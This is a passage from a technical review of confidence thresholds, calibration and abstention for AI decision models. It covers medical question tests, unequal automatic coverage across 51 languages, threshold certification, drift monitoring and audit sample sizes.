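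In three of the six transfers where Jev stayed within the 5% target, it did so by rejecting nothing. These transfers used the threshold from the emotions task, where no value below 1.00 had kept false rejections under the limit. At 1.00 the system never rejects anything, so it caught no missing answers on the other three tasks. With 80 labelled pairs from the news task itself, a new threshold caught 82.5% of missing answers there, with 3.3% false rejections. Labels from the task itself were not always enough, since both models exceeded 5% false rejections on the encyclopedia test even with thresholds fitted on that task.

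The number of options also affected how well the models rejected unsupported requests. In another test, they could reject requests that none of an assistant's 150 functions covered. When the list of candidate functions grew from two to ten, Laya rejected 99% of these requests instead of 83%, but its false rejections rose from 15.2% to 48.8%. Jev's false rejections stayed at about 3%, but the share of unsupported requests it rejected fell from 84% to 75%. A developer who lengthens the list of options may therefore have to test the rejection rule again.

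A threshold that works for one product may also fail for another. hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) describes a test in which decision models scored the 30 documents a search engine returned for each query. Dropping every document that scored below 0.1 had worked for Jev. OpenAI's model gave more extreme probabilities, and on a set of scientific claims the same rule kept only 6% of the documents and lost a quarter of the relevant ones. Because the products have similar interfaces, it is easy to replace one with another without noticing that the same threshold now has a different effect.

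### Medical questions

Medicine is a demanding test of routing because a confident mistake can injure a patient. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on 8,742 items from 15 datasets. The models were Jev 1.13 and 1.14, ten models of similar design and eleven general or medical language models. None was allowed to reason in writing before answering.

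Jev's overall accuracy was about 62%. It scored 75–77% on clinical judgments from text, such as choosing a diagnosis, but 36–39% on tasks based on measurements, such as predicting low blood pressure from recent readings. The best general model scored 58% on those measurement tasks.

In the first test of caution, the researchers replaced the correct option in 2,382 questions with "none of the above", which then became the correct answer. Jev's accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points, to about 66%. Among the questions it had originally answered correctly, Jev chose "none of the above" in 70–71% of cases and mostly switched to one of the remaining diagnoses in the others. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. D3-27B, an open decision model with the highest accuracy in the study, fell from 82.5% to 67.0%.

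The second test kept the right answer and added an option to abstain. Jev 1.13 abstained on 4.5% of questions and got 75.2% of the rest right, compared with 74.9% of all questions without the option. If it had abstained only on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen to about 78%. Adding the option also made Jev slightly less accurate on the questions it still answered, since it had got 75.5% of those right without it. Kev-4B, a smaller open model, abstained on 24% of questions and gained 4 points, but it also did worse on the questions it still answered than it had on those same questions without the option.

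An "abstain" option thus made a poor substitute for a threshold on the probabilities. But the value of a threshold depended on how the researchers had asked the question. They compared two methods:

1. Choice asks for the diagnosis once and returns a probability for each option.
2. Option-wise scoring asks a separate yes-or-no question about each option, then divides each "yes" probability by their total. If appendicitis gets 0.84 and three other diagnoses get 0.02 each, the score for appendicitis is 0.84/0.90, or 0.93.

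Over all questions, Jev was about equally accurate with either method. With a threshold of 0.9, the results differed greatly:

| Method | Coverage | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | 40–42% | 79–80% |
| Option-wise | 19–25% | 90–97% |

The ranges cover the two versions of Jev. With Choice, about a fifth of the automatic answers were wrong, twice the 10% maximum expected from calibrated scores. Jev 1.13 assigned 1,819 answers a probability of 1, and 102 of them were wrong. Option-wise scoring never gave a probability of 1.

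Much of the difference in accuracy came from answering fewer questions. When Du and colleagues kept the top 25% of answers under each method, accuracy was about 90% with Choice and 90–92% with option-wise scoring. For the top 5%, it was 94–95% with Choice and over 99% with option-wise scoring. Option-wise scoring therefore improved the ranking, particularly among the most confident answers, but a higher threshold on Choice would have achieved part of the same effect. Option-wise scoring also multiplies the number of questions.

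Other models showed the opposite pattern. On its top 20% of answers, D3-27B was right 97.9% of the time with Choice and 91.5% with option-wise scoring. A developer can't assume that advice about one decision model holds for another.

The accepted answers were also far from representative of medical work. With option-wise scoring and a threshold of 0.9, 70–78% of them came from two datasets on which Jev was over 94% accurate, and none came from two difficult datasets. An accuracy of 90% on accepted answers would therefore mostly reflect Jev's performance on the easy tasks.

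### A missing "I don't know"

For *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) wrote Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 92 problems in 365 versions. The right probability for each problem is known, whereas most calibration tests have to infer it from many outcomes. Some problems state the probability outright, and others give counts or require a calculation with Bayes' rule. For each version, Porcedda asked Jev all three types of question about the same event, ten times each, and averaged the answers.

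The average distance from the true probability was 0.08 with Noul, 0.11 with Score and 0.24 with Choice. Choice gave very high probabilities to "True" when the event was more likely than not. Molas describes a similar case from social media, in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. A company therefore probably could not solve the base-rate problem just by writing its base rate into the request, at least with Choice.

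Porcedda's explanation is that Choice leaves out a third answer, "uncertain". Let T, U and F be the probabilities of "true", "uncertain" and "false", which add up to 1. If Choice drops U and rescales the other two, it returns

P(True) = T / (T + F).

Suppose T is 0.400, U is 0.367 and F is 0.233. Choice then returns 0.400/0.633, or 0.632. Porcedda estimated T from the answers to Score questions and fitted U with the curve T^α × (1 − T)^β, where α = 0.530 and β = 1.011. The curve explained 83% of the variation in the Choice probabilities.

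This can change a decision. In Porcedda's example, acting wrongly costs 100 and deferring costs 45:

- The raw Choice probability of 0.632 gives an expected cost of 36.8 for acting as if the statement is true. That is less than 45, so the system acts.
- Reversing the distortion gives a probability of 0.400. Acting as if the statement is false now costs 40 on average, so the system does the opposite.
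- Keeping the uncertain share leaves a range from 0.400 to 0.767 for the probability. At worst, acting as if the statement is true costs 60 and acting as if it is false costs 76.7. A cautious system defers.

Reversing the distortion halved the average distance from the true probability, from 0.24 to 0.12. Porcedda also reports that recovering the uncertain share raised the median "soft accuracy" from 0.771 to 0.978. Soft accuracy is 1 minus the distance from the true probability, but the 0.978 figure uses the distance to the nearest end of a range, or zero if the true value lies inside it. The ranges were 0.29 wide on average, so much of the apparent improvement comes from an easier test. Measured the same way as the 0.771, the median after correction is 0.903. Porcedda fitted the curve on Sys1Cal-v1 itself, so the correction may work less well on other data.

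The results show a regular distortion that a developer can partly undo, but they don't establish that Jev computes a hidden "I don't know", and Porcedda does not insist that it does. Choice's number might instead be closer to the probability that "True" is the better of the two options, which would reasonably be high for an event with a 70% chance. But this reading doesn't easily explain why Choice's numbers were much less extreme for events with a chance below 50%.

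Porcedda's results differ from those of Deußer and colleagues, who found Choice well calibrated on most datasets, but the two tested different kinds of questions. Most of Deußer and colleagues' questions had one clear answer, which Jev usually found, while Sys1Cal-v1 contains questions about events that remain uncertain even to someone with all the information. A developer who wants Jev to estimate a probability should therefore test Noul first, while one who wants it to choose among diagnoses has to compare Choice and Noul on labelled cases.

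## One confidence threshold applied to many languages

A company with users in many countries can apply the same confidence threshold to every language, but the scores themselves may depend on the language. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, a 2026 study by Yao, Zhou and colleagues, gives an example in which people ask a voice assistant for the time. OpenAI's typed decision model chose among 59 possible intents, and the system acted on its own if the top probability was at least 0.9:

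| Language | Request | Top answer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | hey siri what's the time | Right | 0.98 | Handled automatically |
| Swahili | hey siri saa ngapi | Right | 0.52 | Sent to a person |
| Javanese | heh siri jam pira | Right | 0.30 | Sent to a person |

The model chose the right intent every time, but only the English speaker got an automatic answer. On other tasks, a shared threshold has instead let through more wrong answers in other languages than in English.

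### The same requests in 51 languages

Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 requests from MASSIVE, a set of commands for voice assistants, to products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, each in 51 languages. The question and the list of intents stayed in English, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users. The researchers fixed the sample, the threshold and the main measure before sending the first request, so the study is confirmatory. Analyses outside such a plan are exploratory and more likely to turn up a pattern that arose by chance.

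The models were less accurate in the other languages, so some loss of coverage was to be expected. The main measure therefore uses only requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. Let B be the set of these requests for language L, and let H be 1 if the system handles a request automatically and 0 if it defers. The paired gap is

gap(L) = (1 / |B|) × Σᵤ [H(u, English) − H(u, L)],

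where u runs over the requests in B. Suppose a model gets 600 requests right in both English and Swahili, and the system handles 450 of them in English and 390 in Swahili. The gap is 60/600, or 10 percentage points.

Averaged over the 50 other languages, the gap was between 8.6 and 11.7 points:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paired gap (points) | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
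| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |

Coverage was lower than in English for all 150 combinations of product and language. The difference was statistically detectable in 44 to 47 of the 50 languages, depending on the product. The gap was about 2 points for Russian, but it reached 37 points for Javanese with OpenAI's model and 39 for Tamil with Microsoft's.

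Selective error stayed fairly low, so on this task the main harm was the loss of automatic service. The share of all requests that a system defers despite having the right answer is

accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error).

For Swahili with OpenAI's model, this is 66% − 36% × 0.942, or about 32%, compared with 22% for English. The study did not measure how long people waited after a deferral or how good the human reviews were.

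Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference in coverage. In another planned analysis, the researchers recalculated coverage as if 75% of answers were right in every language, without changing the rates at which each language's right and wrong answers were handled automatically. English still led the average language by 6.9 to 9.0 points. With OpenAI's model, its lead over Swahili fell from 23 points to about 18.

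Lowering the threshold narrowed the gap but did not close it. In an exploratory test of OpenAI's model on 150 other requests, English's average lead in coverage was 15 points at a threshold of 0.95, 12 at 0.9 and 6 at 0.7.

MASSIVE's versions in other languages are translations from English, which might give English an advantage. An exploratory check therefore used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, each with a human translation into English. Among requests that a model got right in both versions, the systems handled the English translation 25.0 to 33.4 percentage points more often than the original.

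### Why calibration error missed the gap

In OpenAI's model, coverage was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, but expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal this gap. ECE was 4.0% in English and ranged from 2.2% to 5.7% across all the languages, with no detectable difference between English and any other language.

ECE doesn't measure how many scores clear a threshold. Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 English requests a confidence of 0.95 and the other 40 a confidence of 0.55. In another language, it gives all 100 requests a confidence of 0.79. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the model has an accuracy of 79% and an ECE of 0 in both languages. With a threshold of 0.9, the model handles 60 of the English requests and none of the requests in the other language.

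In the other two products, ECE was detectably higher than in English in one language for Microsoft and six for Perplexity, but coverage was detectably lower in 44 and 47 languages, respectively.

### More wrong answers on inference tasks

In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested confidence thresholds on MASSIVE and XNLI. In XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model and task, they used 250 English decisions to fit a threshold that allowed 5% errors among accepted answers, then applied it to eleven other languages.

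On XNLI, the six models they could assess had error rates of 2.3–5.1% in English and 7.8–12.4% in German and French. German and French are both common on the web, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data. On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer answers. Jev's results show both patterns:

| | English | German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese | Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Urdu |
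|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, selective error | 3.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| XNLI, coverage | 63% | 55% | 37% |
| MASSIVE, selective error | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| MASSIVE, coverage | 47% | 39% | 29% |

Jev accepted only 10.8% of the MASSIVE requests in Swahili. The split between tasks was imperfect because the smaller model, Kev-4B, exceeded the 5% target by 9.9 points on Swahili commands.

These results come from the benchmark's development data, and the study had no preregistered hypothesis about thresholds. In an exploratory repeat on new XNLI items, the German and French error rates were 8.4–13.2%, compared with 1.3–3.6% for English. The two datasets also differ in how people translated them, so the task alone may not explain the contrast. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran OpenAI's model on XNLI with a threshold of 0.9. Of the answers accepted at that threshold, 11% were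 wrong in English and 29% in Urdu.

When accuracy falls more than confidence from one language to another, a larger share of the answers accepted at the same threshold will be wrong. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open decision models on the same items in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower in the other languages than in English, but confidence only 1.8 points lower. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted English answers gave an average of 92.6% in the other languages and 90.0% in Tamil. Accepted answers were thus wrong twice as often in Tamil as in English, even though a smaller share of answers was accepted (80%, compared with 85%).

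How far confidence lagged behind accuracy depended on the task. On reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. On inference and sentiment, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and confidence by only 2.2. The loss of accuracy also depended on which general-purpose model the developers had started from. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A high rank on an English leaderboard was only a moderate guide to accuracy across languages.

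### Exam questions in 16 African languages

A model with low accuracy can still be useful if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested whether confidence did this on school and university exam questions that translators had put into 16 African languages. Seven open models chose among four options, and Grimbly used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

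To measure the practical cost, Grimbly asked how many questions a model could answer in an African language without exceeding its own English error rate. Let r(κ, L) be the error rate when the model answers only the share κ of questions on which it is most confident. Coverage at matched risk is

max{κ : r(κ, L) ≤ r(1, English)}.

For example, Qwen2.5-32B was right on 82% of the English questions, so the limit on errors among the questions it answered was 18%. It was right on only 39% of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 0.39/0.82, or about 48%, of them within that limit. With its actual confidence scores, it could answer about 7%.

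Across the seven models, coverage at matched risk was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1–10.4%). Ranking the same answers perfectly would have raised it to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Grimbly chose the thresholds using the same answers it used to calculate coverage, so an operator setting one in advance might do worse.

The gap widened with model size. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Asking the models to state their confidence didn't help either. The ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities in the African languages, and 0.23 for both in English. All of these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the 7.6% figure is weak evidence of what current commercial systems could handle.

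### Weaker confidence or harder questions

There are two possible reasons why confidence ranks answers worse in another language. The model may be worse at recognising its own mistakes in that language, or the same questions may be harder for it there. Confidence tends to rank answers poorly on hard questions in any language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all African-language questions.

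Grimbly tried to separate these explanations by changing the set of English questions in the comparison. Grimbly measured each question's difficulty as the share of 5,226 other models that had answered its English version incorrectly.

| Comparison | English AUROC minus African AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions in both languages | 0.216 |
| Only the hardest English questions, with English accuracy reduced to the African level, against all African-language questions | −0.015 |
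| The same hard questions in both languages | 0.046 |
| Questions grouped into ten bands of equal English difficulty | 0.191 |

The comparison of all questions mixes the two explanations. Discarding correct English answers at random until accuracy matched left the gap unchanged, so the lower share of correct answers alone does not explain it.

Matching accuracy by keeping only hard English questions made the gap disappear, but the models had answered many of these questions wrongly with high confidence. The result shows that confidence was about as informative in the African languages as on the hardest English questions, not that it was equally informative on the same questions.

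When Grimbly grouped questions by their difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the difficulty measure and group weights. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from weaker confidence in the African languages, harder questions or both, because questions that were easy in English were often hard in the other languages. In the four easiest bands, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages.

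Yao and colleagues' paired gap has the same limitation. A model may get a request right in both English and Swahili but rightly be less certain in Swahili, because it makes more mistakes on similar Swahili requests. Assuming 75% right answers in every language doesn't make the requests equally difficult. The confirmatory result shows that one threshold gives unequal service, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, since a better confidence score could fix weak confidence, while harder questions need a more capable model or a translation.

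### A separate threshold for each language

An operator can fit a threshold for each language so that all of them have the same error rate. Yao and colleagues tried this in an exploratory analysis, using 500 labelled requests per language and aiming for 5% selective error. On new requests, the error rate averaged 5.1–5.2% across languages, but coverage remained unequal:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
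|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Average of the other 50 languages | 40.5% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| English lead (points) | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |

At the same coverage, answers in most other languages tend to contain more errors, so a system needs lower coverage in those languages to reach the target. Changing the threshold moves a system along its risk–coverage curve but can't improve the curve.

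*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026), a pre-registered evaluation, reports that Jev's ECE did not grow in Indonesian regional languages, but the model became worse at ranking its own errors.

Separate thresholds for each language offer protection where a shared threshold lets through too many wrong answers. Du and colleagues aimed for 95% accuracy in each language and got 93.7% on new items after fitting the thresholds on 50 labelled examples, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500. Reaching the target lowered average coverage outside English to 73%, and coverage in Tamil to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

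### How many labels a reliable threshold needs

The average error rate can be close to the target even when many individual thresholds miss it. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, individual thresholds gave more than 5% error on new requests about half the time. This is expected because the fitting procedure picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the labelled sample, so the true error rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it.

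A stricter procedure certifies a threshold only if the sample gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. It works as follows:

1. Start at a threshold of 0.99 and count the errors among the labelled requests that score at least that much.
2. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5%. If the probability is 10% or less, the threshold passes.
3. Lower the threshold by 0.01 and repeat until one fails. Use the last threshold that passed.

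Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 45 handled requests to pass, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. If fewer than 45 labelled requests score 0.99 or higher, the procedure stops at the first step and the system defers every request.

The table shows how often the procedure certified a threshold, averaged over languages and 200 random samples:

| Labels per language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
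|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Collecting 500 labels for each of 51 languages takes 25,500 labels, and coverage is still unequal. With those labels, Perplexity's model handled 78% of requests in English and an average of 46% in the other languages, counting a failed certification as zero coverage.

Small technical choices, such as the starting threshold, can also decide the outcome. When the procedure started at 1.00 instead of 0.99, it certified nothing for Microsoft or Perplexity. Neither model ever returned a probability of exactly 1, so the first step had no requests to test.

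### Recalibration

Recalibrating each language separately can correct the scores without letting a system safely answer more questions. Grimbly used Platt scaling to reduce ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage at matched risk stayed at 7.5% on the test half of the data because Platt scaling didn't change the order of the answers.

Recalibration can still make a shared threshold safer where scores are overconfident. Du and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each language on 500 items, which reduced expected calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Using the English temperature for the other languages instead made the models underconfident by 2.1 points in those languages.

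### Prediction sets for each language

Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, tested conformal prediction on news articles in 16 languages spoken in Africa. Their classifier was simple enough to train in minutes on one processor core. It labelled an article automatically if the prediction set contained a single topic and deferred it otherwise.

A single threshold for all languages gave 90% set coverage overall but only 77.5% for Somali, and the system's automatic labels for Somali articles were right 79.5% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each language brought set coverage to between 89.1% and 91.0% in every language and raised the accuracy of automatic Somali labels to 94.4%. But it also raised the share of Somali articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

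The researchers recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, far fewer than the certification procedure above needs. Their guarantee is weaker because it limits wrong automatic labels to an average of 10% of all articles (including those sent to a person), while certification limits errors to 5% of the answers the system handles.

In the same study, a shared threshold failed badly on Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages missing from the training data. The system automatically labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets, but only 34% and 38% of those labels were right, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. When each language had its own threshold, the system deferred at least 95% of tweets in both.

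Conformal thresholds made automatic service less equal across languages when Yao and colleagues applied them to OpenAI's results on MASSIVE. In this exploratory test, every language reached 90% set coverage on average, but the share of requests with a single-label set fell from 27% to 7% for Swahili while rising from 53% to 56% for English. English's lead over the language with the lowest share grew from 30 percentage points to 51. Part of this increase came from rounding. OpenAI returns probabilities to two decimal places, and many of the fitted thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01.

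### Translated instructions and training in more languages

Writing the question and options in the user's language may not improve results. In an exploratory test, Yao and colleagues used language models to translate them for each language, and the paired gap for OpenAI's model grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points. In Japanese, the model's coverage fell from 56% to 27% while its accuracy stayed at 84%. The gap for the other two products changed by less than 3 points, too little to detect.

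Šuppa and Kopčan also found that the effect depended on the model and task. With translated instructions, the probabilities became less accurate on XNLI overall, especially in languages with little web text, although those from OpenAI's model improved. On MASSIVE, the average effect was close to zero.

The gap was much smaller when Yao and colleagues tested XLM-RoBERTa, an older open model that another developer had trained on MASSIVE in all the dataset's languages. Its paired gap was 1.8 points, and it handled 91% of English requests. However, 13.9% of its automatic answers were wrong in Khmer, its worst language, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial products. The gap was small partly because the model's confidence was high in every language. It handled 96% of its correct English answers, so the rate for English could not rise much further. The comparison is exploratory, and the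 models also differ in design and size.

More training data doesn't always close the accuracy gap. In 81 training runs, Du and colleagues found that a few thousand examples in the target language reduced large losses of accuracy but did not eliminate them, and that gains diminished after about 2,000 examples. For some languages, even a competitive classifier may require many labels. Fadli and colleagues needed more than 500 labels per language to match Jev, which had no task-specific training, in nine of ten Indonesian regional languages.

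### Translating requests into English

Translating each request into English before classifying it produced the largest reduction at a threshold of 0.9. Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini and changed nothing else. The analysis was exploratory, though it used the requests from the confirmatory study.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gap at a threshold of 0.9, original requests | 11.2 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
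| Paired gap at 0.9, translated requests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| English lead in coverage at 5% error, original requests | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.9 |
| English lead at 5% error, translated requests | 13.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |

At a threshold of 0.9, coverage for Swahili rose from 36% to 58% with OpenAI's model and from 41% to 72% with Microsoft's. The classifiers now received text in the language for which they gave the highest probabilities.

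Translation helped less at a fixed error rate. A translator can turn an unclear or misunderstood request into a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning, and the classifier may then be confident about it. This may be why selective error for Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% with OpenAI's model and from 4.0% to 6.1% with Perplexity's. An operator with a 5% target has to raise the threshold to offset such errors, which lowers coverage. For OpenAI's model, the increase in coverage at the 5% target was too small to detect.

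MASSIVE's requests were first written in English, so translating them back might recover the original wording. This happened for 18.4% of requests, but without them the gap at the 0.9 threshold was still only 1.1 to 1.7 points. Machine translation also helped with requests that people had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Coverage rose from 60% to 78% with OpenAI's model, from 43% to 81% with Microsoft's and from 66% to 85% with Perplexity's, and accuracy rose with all three.

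Translation helped less with exam questions. When Grimbly translated them with a small open model, the AUROC gap at equal English difficulty closed by only about a quarter. Weak translation may explain part of this, since the translator's quality limits the classifier's performance. Translating into a language other than English can also help. When Fadli and colleagues gave Jev human translations of regional-language sentences into Indonesian, its accuracy rose by up to 37.2 points, with the largest gains in languages distant from Indonesian.

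Even on MASSIVE, translation helped some languages less than others. With all three products, Khmer had the lowest coverage after translation and was still 14 to 17 points behind English.

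## Checking scores and thresholds after launch

An operator chooses a threshold using labelled data from before launch, but the data then change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this situation. The system answers only when it has a certified threshold for keeping errors below a set limit. Despite its name, it runs on open general-purpose models, not TypeSafe's Jev. Under changed conditions, its error averaged well below a 10% limit but exceeded that limit in some conditions.

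### How SHIFT-JEV decides when to abstain

For each item, SHIFT-JEV computes a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is wrong. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines several signals:

- the probability of the top option, its lead over the second, how widely the model spreads its probability, and the number of options;
- the total probability that the model gives to valid option numbers, as opposed to other text;
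- for the smaller of the two main models, how much the answer changes when the options appear in a different order.

The researchers fitted the risk score on half of their calibration data and certified a threshold on the other half. The calibration data came from four familiar tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and two others used to simulate change. They used the same kind of certification procedure as the study of 51 languages, starting with the strictest threshold and requiring 90% confidence that the error rate was below the limit.

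The full system also monitors incoming items and switches to a cautious threshold if an item looks unlike the familiar data or a drift test has raised an alarm. This is the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on the familiar tasks and one on the rehearsal tasks. A simpler version uses only the first group of signals and a single threshold certified on all six tasks.

### How often the limit broke

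Saeed and colleagues tested both versions in nine changed environments. These included bank customers' questions with 77 possible answers, exam questions, news with a lopsided mix of topics, and familiar questions with reworded options. They trained each model three times, which gives 27 tests per method. With a limit of 10%, the results were:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Selective error | Tests above 10% |
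|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Top probability, certified threshold | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SHIFT-JEV, simpler version | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SHIFT-JEV, full system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Top probability, certified threshold | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SHIFT-JEV, simpler version | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | SHIFT-JEV, full system | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

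All these scores ranked errors about equally well, so the risk score's advantage on the smaller model probably came from how well its threshold carried over to new tasks. A top probability of 0.6 means something different with 3 options than with 77, and the risk score accounts for the number of options. Thresholds on Jev's probabilities had also failed when researchers moved them between tasks.

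Some cases were worse than average. In a simulated switch to exam questions, the simpler version with the larger model answered 66.5% of the questions and got 16.0% of those wrong. The full system's cautious threshold reduced the error rate to 12.5%, which was still above the limit. Five of the full system's six failures with the larger model came from the same training run, because one lenient threshold can fail in many environments at once.

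The full system never broke the 5% limit, but in five of six training runs this was because no threshold passed and the system abstained on everything, even on familiar tasks. Readers therefore also need to know coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, to interpret a count of broken limits.

Like the conformal guarantee, the certificate covers only items from the same source as the labelled data. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts. When they removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, the full system still answered about 60% of the items. After a shift, a certificate shows at best how the system performed at launch, and only new labels can show whether the limit still holds.

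Using the cautious threshold for every item gave the fewest failures, three with the smaller model and two with the larger. It lowered the larger model's coverage by about 7 points. The researchers found this after looking at the results, so it needs confirmation on other data.

### How many decisions to check

SHIFT-JEV uses a standard limit on the error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works for an audit. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and an auditor checks n automatic decisions at random. The probability of finding at most k errors is

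Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If this probability is 10% or less, the auditor can conclude with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The required sample grows with each error found:

| Errors found | Decisions needed | Error rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
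| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |

A small audit will often fail a good system. If the true error rate is 3%, a system has only a 25% chance of passing an audit that allows no errors in a sample of 45. It has a 69% chance of passing one that allows up to ten errors in a sample of 306.

The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance. Checking 45 decisions, finding an error and then extending the sample to 77 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system with a true error rate of 5% would pass this audit 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% if the sample size were fixed.

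Setting a separate error limit for each group means checking more decisions. To be 90% confident about ten groups at once, the auditor can split the 10% chance of a wrong pass among them, as Salem and colleagues did with their error budgets. Each group then needs 90 error-free decisions instead of 45, or 130 if each sample contains one error, for a total of 900 or 1,300. If a group accounts for only 2% of automatic decisions, a simple random sample would need about 4,500 decisions to include 90 from that group. Sampling each group separately takes fewer decisions, and the auditor can weight the results by group size to calculate the overall error rate.

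### A monitoring procedure

An operator could use these audits in a routine like the following:

1. Label a random sample of automatic decisions and another of deferred ones. If a system handles 8,000 of 10,000 posts and gets 5% of them wrong, none of those 400 confident errors is in the queue that staff review. The deferred sample shows whether the threshold is too strict.
2. Calculate coverage, selective error and calibration for each group. Coverage needs no labels, so the operator can track it daily.
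3. Keep the model version, settings and prompt fixed, and record them with every decision.
4. Between audits, test for drift in the incoming items and in the system's answers.
5. If errors exceed the limit, raise the threshold at once, and recalibrate when there are enough new labels.
6. Audit again, using labels that played no part in choosing the new threshold.

### Late labels and swayed reviewers

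A moderator can label a post the same day, but a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays. An audit of the bank's system then shows how it performed a year ago. Early outcomes can also mislead, because some borrowers default within months, while nobody can finish repaying a one-year loan until the year is over. The bank should judge each loan after the same fixed period.

Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that don't have the capacity to track every prediction that is waiting for a label, and proposes choosing which ones to follow and for how long.

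Seeing the model's answer may sway reviewers. Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of its automatic decisions, and reviewers accept half of the wrong answers. The audit will measure an error rate of 5%. Hiding the model's answer and score from reviewers prevents this, but their own mistakes then raise the measured error rate. With two possible labels and reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, independently of the model, the audit would measure 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%. A second reviewer, who also can't see the model's answer, could settle the cases where the first reviewer and the model disagree.

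### Changes to the model's settings

A threshold can fail even when the incoming data stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and quantization of eight small language models. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer to difficult exam questions 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when fitted under the same settings the model was using, but the average fell to 63.9% when they were fitted under the 11 other combinations of settings, with a worst result of 50.8%.

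Lowering the temperature can remove the right answer from the set. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one has a probability of 0.30, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. If the operator lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.16, so the set no longer includes it.

The loss of coverage varied between models and datasets, and in some cases coverage rose, so a developer can't apply a standard correction. It is safest to calibrate with the exact settings in use and repeat the audit before changing them. If the settings can't be held constant, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest fitting a threshold for each combination of settings and using the threshold that gives the largest sets.

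### Testing for drift

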